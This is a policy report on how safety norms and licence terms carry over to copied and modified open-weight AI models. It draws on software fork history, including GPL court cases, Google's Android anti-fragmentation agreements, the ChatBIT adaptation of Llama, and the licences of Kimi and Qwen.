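# What forks of open software infrastructure teach about governing open-weight AI models

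## What a fork is, in software and in model weights

A fork is a copy of a shared project that its new holder develops separately from the original. The word comes from open-source software, which anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Programmers call the original project and its maintainers "upstream", and those who copy it, change it or build on it "downstream". Most downstream users never fork anything. They take each new version as it appears and send any improvements back as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers may accept or refuse. A fork begins when someone stops following the maintainers and develops the copy differently. The licence already permits this, and the maintainers cannot take the copy back.

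AI companies now release some of their models in a similar way. Outsiders can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of these open-weight models. This raises the question for governments and safety researchers of whether the safety norms and legal controls around such a model still apply once someone in another country has copied and altered it.

This report compares open-weight models with four older cases from software. Android is Google's operating system for phones. Any manufacturer may build on its freely licensed core, the Android Open Source Project, without including Google's apps and services. HarmonyOS is the operating system that Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, brought to its phones after US trade restrictions cut off its access to Google's services in 2019. RISC-V is an instruction set, the specification of the commands a processor can execute, and chip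 designers anywhere may use it without paying a fee. The fourth case is source code for encrypting messages, which programmers printed in books and posted online in the 1990s, when US law still controlled strong encryption as a weapon.

### Code, standards, weights and services

People often use "open" to mean several things. Open-source code is the text programmers write, which a computer uses to build the running program, so anyone who has it can change any part of the program and rebuild it. An open standard, such as RISC-V, is only a specification. A company that adopts RISC-V must still design a chip, and if the design departs from the standard, the chip may not run programs others have written for RISC-V.

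An open-weight model is closer to a finished product. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes a language model as "an enormous collection of numbers", which training adjusts until the system predicts text well. An open-weight release gives outsiders those numbers. Users of a hosted service send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model itself.

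Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026. The model was at first available only as a hosted service, and outsiders could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within days Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and the customers it turned away could not get the model anywhere else. On 27 July it published the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. From then on, a company with enough hardware could run K3 without a Moonshot account.

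Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open weights. Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four. Leading open models take two to five months to match closed ones on some benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). A fork of a leading open model therefore starts not far behind the best commercial models.

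### What the holder of the weights can do

The simplest use is to run the model privately. A holder can also compress it by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, but usually loses some accuracy. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the weights. Training an adapter takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of extra weights that work with them. Holders can also merge models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes the usual method as averaging the parameters of several parent models. Each modified model is a derivative model, and holders can run or modify a model without telling the upstream developer.

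The holder usually lacks the training data, and often the training code too. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires developers to provide "sufficiently detailed information" about the data before it will count a model as open source. Few models meet this requirement, and Mozilla found none that did among sixteen notable open releases. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

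Exceptions include the US research institute Ai2 (2026), which publishes its training data along with its weights, and a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released weights, data and training code together. Kimi K3 falls somewhere between. Moonshot added a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) does not list training data as part of the release. Someone who downloads K3 can alter it in many ways but cannot retrain it from scratch with some of the data left out.

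### From a base release to its derivatives

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew their family trees. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, whose base model had eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of them quantized versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, one of them far more than the other. In all, the family had 146 derivatives over five generations. A model near the bottom of that tree may include changes by several people IBM has never dealt with.

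Qwen, the model series of the Chinese company Alibaba, has the largest family of derivatives. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them in August 2026, with some 180 to 210 new ones a day. Ifeng reported that the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with that daily rate. Most are small pieces of work. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset, lists a somewhat lower total of 134,553, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized versions.

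Qwen also leads Meta's Llama in downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models in *The ATOM Report* and counted 942.1 million cumulative downloads for Qwen by March 2026, against 476.0 million for Llama.

All of these numbers are rough. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice what Hugging Face counted in August. Hugging Face's own count relies on uploaders to name a parent model in an optional field that nobody verifies. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' descent, cites a finding that more than 60 percent of models on the site document no parent. Download counts both overstate and understate use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated testing inflates the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions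 of customers adds one.

Downloads are also extremely uneven, and most derivatives reach very few users. According to Hugging Face's summer report, covered by the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads.

Two other findings bear more directly on control. Longpre and colleagues found that a few groups that compress and repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads, so many users get their copy from someone other than the model's maker. The summer report found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Among the largest open models, then, it is now mostly Americans who adapt Chinese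 models, although the worry about models being copied and altered abroad easily brings to mind the reverse.

### What might follow a copy

People who ask whether safety "follows" a model downstream may mean a legal duty, a property of the weights or a shared practice, and these behave quite differently.

A licence or a statute places a legal duty on a person, and that duty can be enforced only where somebody can find the person and bring a case. Copies also do not always keep the original licence. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child carried a different licence in 15 percent of them.

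Anyone who copies a model's weights also copies the properties stored in them, whether or not they know about them. One such property is evidence of which model the weights came from. *modelDNA* lists at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers could still detect a model's parentage after fine-tuning, merging or quantization. In September 2024 the developer of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but other people compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is also stored in the weights, although a holder who can train the model further can try to remove it.

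A shared practice is something developers keep up because their peers expect it or because it helps them. Documentation is the best-measured example. Developers on Hugging Face describe their models in a "model card", which may cover intended uses and known risks. Nearly every model with a recorded parent or derivative has a card, so the practice does carry over to derivatives, but their cards tend to be less thorough. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

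The same derivative can therefore keep the traces of its ancestry while its licence changes and its documentation shrinks to a template. Judging a means of control requires knowing what it applies to, who can enforce it, and what a forker loses by ignoring it. For Kimi K3, all three changed in July 2026. In the middle of the month, Moonshot's control applied to accounts on its own service. Moonshot could enforce its rules alone, and a customer who broke them could lose access to the model. After 27 July, any conditions applied to a file on someone else's disk. Enforcing them would take a court or regulator with power over the holder, and a holder beyond the reach of either could ignore the conditions and still have a working model.

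### How far the open-source comparison holds

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), a reply to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, addresses the comparison with software most directly. Zuckerberg had argued that open models would overtake closed ones and be safer, citing Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. Nobel and colleagues accept part of his argument, agreeing that outsiders can test an open model for faults, small firms can build on it without paying to train their own, and common tools make products easier to combine.

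Their objection is that models like Llama are not open in the way that made Linux succeed, and they prefer to call them "open-access". Part of the problem is legal, and Meta could fix that by rewriting the licence. The missing training data is a deeper problem. Without it, they argue, outsiders cannot predict the effects of a change well enough to submit it as a pull request, and they cannot truly fork the model. Apple could build the core of its operating systems from other people's open-source code because it had the source, but an engineer with the weights of Llama 2 could not have used them to build Llama 3. Training compresses the data and loses much of it, so nobody can recover the data from the weights. A downstream developer who finds a deep flaw may have to ask the original company to fix it, much as the customer of a closed model would.

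They think the comparison is weakest on safety. Published weights make it easier for bad actors to strip out a model's safeguards, and outside testers cannot trace a fault to its source in the data. They concede that the difficulty of building on bare weights might limit misuse a little.

Nobel and colleagues go too far when they write that Meta withheld Llama's architecture as well as its data, because nobody can run a set of weights without knowing the model's architecture. Their definition of a fork is a larger problem. It requires complete control over the project's core development, and hardly any of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives would meet that standard. The definition is sensible for asking whether Meta will face competitors built from its own model, but it is the wrong test for safety, because someone can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it without being able to build the next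 version. An altered open-weight model is a fork in the broader sense of a copy developed separately, though its holder depends on someone upstream for the next generation.

That dependence doesn't necessarily give the upstream developer much leverage, because downstream developers can switch to another model without rebuilding the one they leave. Nobel and colleagues expected Meta's hold on the training data to give it control over whatever succeeded Llama. But Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69 percent.

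## Licence terms that bind whoever copies

An open licence can bind people who never signed it, because copyright law forbids anyone to copy, change or distribute a protected work without the owner's permission. The licence gives everyone that permission on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying, changing or distributing infringes copyright.

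The GNU General Public License, or GPL, has worked this way since the early 1990s. Section 5 of version 2 (SPDX, *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*) lets recipients decline the licence, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". Section 4 ends a violator's rights automatically, but people who got their copies from the violator keep their rights as long as they comply. Under section 6, each new recipient gets a licence directly from the original owner, however many times the program has been passed on, so the owner can sue a company they have never dealt with.

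The GPL is a copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a GPL-licensed program must offer the whole of it on the same terms and make the source code available. The licence puts no limits on running the program.

Android uses both kinds of open licence. Its Linux kernel is under the GPL, but most of the Android Open Source Project (AOSP) is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that requires little more than keeping the notices. In AOSP's *Contributor license agreements and headers*, Google explains that even a milder relative of the GPL would oblige phone makers to let customers modify parts of the software, which most makers don't want. Google encourages open devices, but "we don't think it's our place to force them to do so". A company that forks Android and sells phones must therefore publish its kernel changes but can keep nearly all its other changes secret. Most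 of Google's control over phone makers has come from separate contracts with them.

### Copyleft in court

Harald Welte led the small team that maintained netfilter/iptables, the firewall in the Linux kernel. In 2004 he found his code in router firmware that a company offered on its German website without mentioning the GPL or supplying the source. District Court of Munich I's *Judgment* (2004) omits the defendant's full name, but *Sitecom appeal against preliminary injunction turned down* (2004), on the campaign site gpl-violations.org, identifies it as Sitecom. Welte sent a warning on 18 March, applied for an injunction on 1 April and got it the next day. The court barred Sitecom from distributing the software unless it referred to the GPL, attached the licence text and made the source code available without a licence fee. It upheld the order after a hearing in May.

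The judges did not need to decide whether Sitecom had ever accepted the licence, because it had either accepted the terms and lost its rights by breaking them, or never had any rights. They also considered the penalty mild, since a violator could regain its rights by complying.

Sitecom's other defence was that it was a support company and its Dutch parent did the distributing. But the German version of the website named only the German subsidiary, and the court held that the subsidiary was at least contributing to the infringement. Welte got his order quickly partly because the company had a German address.

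Courts can also award money. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay €800,000 in damages and €60,000 in costs, according to the judgment in *Entre Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024). Orange had put a modified copy of LASSO, a login library by the small firm Entr'Ouvert, into a French government website without meeting the GPL's conditions. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011 and had to prove that LASSO was original enough for copyright. Two of its developers described design choices they could have made differently, and the court accepted that these went beyond "automatic and constraining logic". That may be difficult to show for model weights.

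### Use restrictions in model licences

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) resembles copyleft in requiring anyone who distributes the model, a derivative of it or a product containing it to "provide a copy of this Agreement with any such Llama Materials". The agreement incorporates a separate use policy, so the restrictions on use are meant to bind anyone who receives the weights. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model.

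Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same words appear in the policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", so on paper, a person who fine-tunes Llama 4 to remove its refusals breaches the policy.

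The Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are a family of licences that allow free use and modification of a model, list forbidden uses, and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same list on the next recipient.

These licences try to control different things from the GPL. The GPL's conditions apply when somebody distributes software, and Welte could find the evidence on a public website. Llama's use policy mostly covers what people do with the model on their own machines, where Meta can't see it.

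Most popular models have no use restrictions in their licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 models and found that 61.4 percent used permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8 percent had custom licences with use restrictions, and 3.4 percent were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate use policy.

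Chinese developers have released many of their best-known models on permissive terms. DeepSeek restricted the use of its earlier models by agreement, but released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 that April. Moonshot has added conditions over time. In July 2025 it added one paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, quoted by Willison, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Kimi K3 has its own licence. According to ChatSlide (2026), it keeps those thresholds for branding and also requires companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their yearly revenue passes $20 million. These added conditions protect Moonshot's income and reputation and are unrelated to safety.

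### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that they had built on Llama. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, a research body of the People's Liberation Army, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. The Decoder gives the base model as Llama-13B, while TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* gives it as Llama 2 13B. The researchers trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and some experts doubted that so little data could make the chatbot very useful.

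In November 2024, Reuters broke the story that Chinese researchers had used a Meta model to develop AI for military use. In Daily Maverick's (2024) version of the story, Meta's director of public policy called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Reuters added that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms because its models are public. A second statement, quoted in Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI.

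Meta could have expected very little from a lawsuit. The Llama 3.2 licence requires all disputes to be heard in California courts. If a similar clause covered ChatBIT's base model, Meta would have had to sue the Beijing researchers there and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Some of the researchers worked for a foreign army, which could have claimed immunity. Meanwhile, the researchers would still have had the weights. The breach came to light only because they published a paper about their work.

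A Chinese army laboratory starting the same project now would have little reason to use Llama, because it could choose a stronger Chinese model under an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence without breaking any terms.

### How often the terms get lost

Licence terms also disappear when nobody means any harm. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced them from training data to models to finished applications in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. They then parsed each file for code that runs a model, to exclude programs that only named one in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.

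They then compared the licence of each model with that of each project using it. They judged that 35.5 percent of the 362,424 pairs broke the model's terms. In 84.9 percent of these violations, the model had a special AI licence and the project had a permissive one. Among all pairs where the model had an AI licence, the project kept a licence of that type in only 0.4 percent.

The 35.5 percent depends heavily on what counts as a violation. When the team applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility table to the data, the rate fell to 3.2 percent, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1 percent. The team says this is because older tables don't cover the restrictions in AI licences. The team's rules require an application to include the model's licence terms even if the application's code has a different licence. But many programs merely fetch a model when they run. Meta's pass-on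 clause applies to products and services that contain Llama, and a short script that downloads Llama arguably doesn't contain it. Some of the 35.5 percent may therefore not be breaches. Even so, a person who installs such a program sees an MIT licence and may never learn that the model's licence forbids some uses.

Derivative models are a clearer case, because a fine-tune contains its parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues found that when a derivative's licence differs from its parent's, it tends to be more permissive. Gemma's licence forbids certain uses, but when developers relabel a derivative of a model under that licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which forbid none. The researchers infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

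### Whether copyright covers weights

Welte could stop Sitecom without proving that it had agreed to the licence, because he owned the copyright in the code. If nobody owns a copyright in model weights, someone who never accepted the licence needs no permission to copy them.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American law probably gives no copyright in model weights, because it protects only what a human author has created, and an algorithm sets the weights' values. Even if a court found enough human authorship, they think it would probably treat weights as functional objects, which copyright doesn't protect. There was still no settled precedent in August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The French test looks no easier to meet, because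 nobody chooses the individual weights. A model developer's staff choose the data and the training method, whereas Entr'Ouvert's developers could point to lines of code and explain why they had written them that way.

The EU's database right, which protects investment in assembling data, may offer another route. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that it could cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. Few of the developers discussed here would benefit, because only makers based in the EU can hold the right. The French company Mistral might qualify, but Meta's American parent company and Alibaba probably would not. The paper also suggests treating weights as a copy of the training data or a work derived from it. That would give writers and publishers whose work went into the model a claim over the weights, but it would do little to help a developer enforce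 its own licence.

Use restrictions face a further obstacle even where copyright exists. Henderson and Lemley cite an American ruling that breaking a software licence term can infringe copyright if the term is connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. A duty to supply source code with each copy has that connection, but a ban on military use has a much weaker one.

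Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the contract. Meta's licence treats using or distributing Llama as agreement. That may work against a company that clicked "I Accept" on Meta's site, but is much weaker against someone who took a compressed copy from a third party that had relabelled it as MIT-licensed. The developer would also have to show how much the breach cost it. Entr'Ouvert sold commercial licences for LASSO, and most of its award compensated it for the licence fee that Orange should have paid, according to DLA Piper's *Wake-up call for open source users* (2024). Meta gives Llama away to all but the largest companies, so it would have trouble putting a figure on its loss.

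Meta might also not want to sue, and it's doubtful that anyone else could. A US case about televisions may let more people enforce the GPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio set in 2018, found GPL code in it and sued for the source code in 2021. It sued as a customer rather than as an author of the code, as Baker Botts explains. Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* reported that the trial would begin in August 2026. A win could help other buyers demand code that the GPL entitles them to. It would do less for a person harmed by a misused model, because Meta's use policy contains no promise to that person.

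### Large companies

Licences do influence large companies, which have known addresses, money to lose and lawyers who read the terms. Google chose Apache 2.0 for Android partly because phone makers disliked the alternatives, and the phone makers would have had little reason to care if they had expected to ignore the terms. DLA Piper told its clients to treat the Orange ruling as a reason to check their own compliance. Jewitt and colleagues also found that one restrictive type of licence, copyleft, was kept more often than the rest. Of the links from copyleft models, 25.3 percent led to projects that were also copyleft, against 0.4 percent for AI licences. Copyleft's long record in court may be one reason, though developers who choose copyleft models may also believe in copyleft itself.

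A company that takes licences seriously can also avoid a restriction by choosing one of the many popular models under permissive licences. If it keeps the restricted model, it has to do only what the licence requires. Cursor, a San Francisco company, built the coding models Composer 2 and 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K2.5 has a modified MIT licence with the same revenue and user thresholds for attribution as K2. Cursor is within reach of American courts, so Moonshot could plausibly sue it for failing to credit Kimi. But the attribution clause would not let Moonshot require Cursor to keep the model's safeguards.

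## How Google kept Android makers from shipping incompatible versions

Google had far more control over phone makers than Moonshot has over Cursor, even though Android's main licence requires less than Kimi's. Makers that wanted Google's apps had to sign separate agreements that limited what they could do with Android's free code.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) describes these agreements in detail. The judgment ended a dispute that began with an industry group's complaint in 2013. Google had a business reason to care what happened to code it gave away. It makes most of its money from its search engine and wanted people to keep using it when they moved from computers to phones, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2025), which advised the court. Google bought the company behind Android in 2005. By July 2018, about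 80 percent of smart mobile devices ran Android, according to the European Commission.

### The agreements a maker had to sign

A device maker that wanted the Play Store, Google's app store, needed a Mobile Application Distribution Agreement, which licensed a bundle called Google Mobile Services that also includes Gmail, Maps and YouTube. The agreement required the maker to pre-install Google's search app and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Google offered it only to makers that had already signed an Anti-Fragmentation Agreement, promising that every device they sold with Android or an Android fork would meet the minimum technical standard in Google's Compatibility Definition Document.

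Makers check their devices with Google's Compatibility Test Suite, a free program that detects major departures from the standard, according to *Appendix E* (2022) of a market study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google calls the standard a low baseline that leaves makers free to customise their phones. The CMA's later *Appendix C* (2025) lists some of the requirements, including a display, a microphone, a minimum screen size and basic security features. A fork can meet the standard, and the agreement barred makers only from selling forks that did not.

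The Anti-Fragmentation Agreement covered a maker's whole range. Suppose a company sells ten phone models with the Play Store, each earning €10 million a year, and expects that one of them would earn €12 million with an incompatible fork, even without Google's apps. Selling that phone would break the agreement, and the company could then lose the Play Store on the other nine. If those became unsaleable, it would lose €90 million a year to gain €2 million. Even a one-in-thirty chance of enforcement would mean an expected loss of €3 million a year, more than the gain. The Commission found that Google monitored compliance and enforced the terms.

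South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC, 2021), found that the agreement also covered smart watches and televisions. Makers also had to sign it to get early access to Android's code. Google gave approved makers each new version about six months before publishing it, so a maker that refused to sign would have started work on its next phones half a year behind its competitors.

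### Functions outside the open code

Phone buyers want the Play Store for its apps. Many of those apps also depend on Google Play Services, background software in Google Mobile Services. It provides interfaces that other companies' apps use for notifications, location, advertising and security.

To alert passengers when their car arrives, the developer of a taxi app can use Google's notification interface instead of building one. On a phone with Google Mobile Services, Play Services handles the alert. On a fork without those services, the app may install and open normally, but the alert never comes unless the developer adapts the app to a different notification service. The developer has little reason to do that work for a fork with few users, and buyers have little reason to choose a phone on which apps don't work properly.

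Google had practical reasons for putting functions in Play Services. A function in the Android Open Source Project reaches existing phones only when their makers send out a new version of Android, and Google told the CMA that many makers do so late or never. Google can update Play Services itself through the Play Store, even on phones with an old version of Android. Google also said that some functions contain proprietary software or need to contact its servers.

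Whatever the motive, Android's open code provided less and less of what apps needed. Google did not dispute that the gap between its own interfaces and the open code widened throughout the period the European case covered, from 2011 to 2018. Google estimated that by April 2022, 70 to 80 percent of Play Store apps used at least one Play Services interface. It cautioned that this figure was a poor guide to the cost of adapting those apps, which is fair, since an app may use a single interface for something minor. But Google also said its own apps would need new versions to work without Play Services, and that the cost could be significant.

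Meeting Google's compatibility requirements does not guarantee access to Google's services. Huawei's phones in 2022 used a version of Android that met those requirements, but they had to rely on Huawei's own services.

### Makers that turned forks down

Alibaba, which now publishes the Qwen models, tried to sell an Android fork called Aliyun. According to the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the phone maker K-Touch released an Aliyun phone in 2011, but could release no more after Google responded by cutting off its access to the Play Store. The KFTC also says that Acer was about to launch an Aliyun phone in 2012, but cancelled at the last minute after Google warned that launching it would violate the Anti-Fragmentation Agreement. In its final European appeal, Google did not contest the lower court's findings on Aliyun's failure.

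Amazon met the same obstacle with its fork, Fire OS. It had planned its first tablet, the Kindle Fire, with LG in 2011, but the project collapsed when it emerged that LG would be breaking its agreement with Google and could lose early access to Android's code. Amazon then looked for a phone maker in 2012 and 2013. The KFTC names HTC, Sony, Samsung, LG and ZTE among those that declined for fear of breaching the agreement. The European Commission counted six refusals from the largest makers, which told Amazon that a Fire OS phone would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

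In August 2013 Samsung released a smart watch, the Galaxy Gear, that ran its own modified version of Android. Google objected that launching the watch with 70 apps from other developers broke the Anti-Fragmentation Agreement, and Samsung moved its watches to Tizen, an unrelated operating system with almost no apps. In 2021 it replaced Tizen with Google's watch software. The agreement left Samsung free to use an entirely different system but barred it from using an incompatible version of Android, even though Android's licence let anyone modify the software.

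In September 2021 the KFTC fined Google 207.4 billion won (about $177 million) after an investigation that began in 2016, The Korea Times (2021) reported. The KFTC also barred Google from requiring device makers to sign the Anti-Fragmentation Agreement to get the Play Store or early access to code. Google challenged the decision, but in January 2024 the Seoul High Court found that it had used its dominance to force the terms on makers, according to *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025). By then the fine was 224.93 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Court upholds antitrust fine against Google for allegedly enforcing Android OS*.

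The KFTC also argued that the agreements cemented Google's monopoly. Among operating systems that outside phone makers can license, which excludes Apple's, Google's share rose from 38 percent in 2010 to 97.7 percent in 2019. But the share had already reached 87.4 percent in 2012, and Android could have grown that fast because makers and buyers liked it. The refusals are stronger evidence that the agreements kept forks off the market, because makers gave the agreements as their reason.

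### The European case

The European Commission fined Google €4.343 billion on 18 July 2018 for four practices. Google required phone makers that wanted the Play Store to take its search app too, and those that wanted either one to take Chrome. It licensed the store and the search app only to makers that accepted its anti-fragmentation terms. It also shared advertising revenue with makers and mobile networks that kept rival search services off an agreed range of devices.

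In September 2022 the EU's lower court, the General Court, annulled the finding on revenue sharing because the Commission had made errors in its economic analysis and had denied Google a proper hearing on it. The court upheld the rest and set the fine at €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal (case C-738/22 P). Google cannot appeal further (Horne, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*, 2026). The fine covers the three remaining practices together, so nobody can say how much of it is for the anti-fragmentation terms.

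The finding against those terms is also narrower than the size of the fine suggests. According to paragraph 86 of the judgment, the agreements were abusive only because they stopped makers from selling devices with an incompatible fork "even if no Google apps were pre-installed on those devices". The Commission never disputed Google's right to demand compatibility on devices that carried its apps. It also did not treat Google's refusal to supply its interfaces to forks as an abuse, although it considered the refusal as context because makers that needed the interfaces had to sign the agreements. In the example of the ten phones, Google could require nine to pass its tests and refuse its apps to the tenth, but it could not keep the tenth off the market by threatening to withhold its apps from the other nine.

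Google argued that if it was entitled to keep its interfaces from forks, makers would have avoided forks anyway, so the Commission should have examined what would have happened without the agreements. Google also blamed Fire OS's failure on other things, including its lack of the Play Store. The General Court accepted that there might have been other causes but said they were not independent of Google's own policy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission could prove cause and effect from a range of evidence and did not have to determine what would have happened without the agreements.

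That settles the legal question. The agreements did deprive Fire OS of its most promising manufacturers, but it is much less certain that people would have bought Fire OS phones without the Play Store, which Google could lawfully have withheld.

### Google's justifications

Google mainly defended its restrictions as a way to prevent fragmentation, in which a platform splits into versions that cannot run one another's apps. Developers must then write an app several times or ignore some users, and buyers can't be sure that an app will work on their phone. Google told the CMA that fragmentation had caused the collapse of Symbian, which had an estimated 73 percent of the mobile market in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2013. Symbian was also competing with the iPhone and Android in those years, so fragmentation was probably not the only cause.

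The General Court found this defence irrelevant because nobody had objected to Google protecting compatibility among phones with its own apps. That need could not justify keeping other phones off the market. Google also argued that fragmentation had threatened Android's survival. The court thought Android's market power, which Google had not disputed, was enough to answer that argument. It declined to decide whether fragmentation would have hurt or helped the industry.

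Google can reasonably object that Android's growth isn't evidence that the agreements were unnecessary if they helped produce that growth. Google also first asked for them when Android was new and might have failed. But Android was already growing quickly by 2011, when the infringement began.

Google also wanted to protect its reputation, since buyers might blame it for a bad fork. The General Court replied that Google could forbid makers from using the names "Google" and "Android" on phones running forks, which would restrict competition less than keeping the phones off the market. Google called this inadequate but gave no detailed evidence. It also complained that others would profit from its technology without contributing. The court answered that Google had accepted this when it chose to publish the source code.

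The General Court concluded from Google's own documents that Google had knowingly used the agreements to limit incompatible forks' access to the market.

On appeal, Google argued that the General Court had not properly examined its justifications. The Court of Justice dismissed this part of the appeal as inadmissible, because it hears appeals only on points of law and Google was asking it to reassess the facts. The General Court's rejection of the justifications therefore stands, though the Court of Justice did not weigh the evidence itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Google Android* (2026), states more broadly that the General Court "was entitled to reject" the justifications.

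### Google's leverage after 2018

In 2016, Google replaced the Anti-Fragmentation Agreement with a similar Android Compatibility Commitment. After the Commission's decision, Google changed the terms for phones and tablets sold in the UK and the European Economic Area. Makers may now sell devices running incompatible forks there alongside their compatible ones, though not under the Android name or with Google's apps.

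Google still rewards makers that stay with its version. Under the European terms, makers pay a fee for each device with Google's apps, but Google pays them to promote its search app and browser and may also share revenue with them. The CMA examined five makers that accounted for about 75 percent of Android smartphones in the UK in 2024 and found that each received substantially more from Google than it paid. The CMA considers these payments a barrier to any competing mobile platform. In Europe, a maker that tries a fork on one phone gives up Google's apps and payments on that phone, but no longer risks losing the Play Store on its other devices.

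### What an open-weight developer could withhold

Google has leverage over phone makers because most buyers outside China want its services on their phones. A downloaded model doesn't depend on its developer's services in this way, and it keeps working if the developer and the user have a dispute. To gain similar leverage, a developer would have to offer something else that the user needs, most likely hosted access, early releases, certification or its brand.

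Hosted access is valuable to companies without the hardware to run a large model. Moonshot could close the account of a customer that removed safeguards or broke its rules, but now that Kimi K3's weights are public, that customer could look for another host.

K3's licence requires larger hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some leverage over them. Moonshot could add safety terms to that agreement, much as Google made compatibility a condition of access to the Play Store. If the hosts respected the licence or a court enforced it, the terms would cover the hosts through which many customers use K3, but not anyone who runs K3 privately.

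A developer could also give partners new weights before the public release in return for safety commitments. The six-month head start Google gave mattered to phone makers because they had to design and test a physical product. Hosts and application companies would also like to be ready on launch day, but an excluded company could catch up once the weights came out, or use a competitor's model in the meantime. Early access would be a stronger incentive if the developer stopped publishing its best weights, but that would mean giving up open release.

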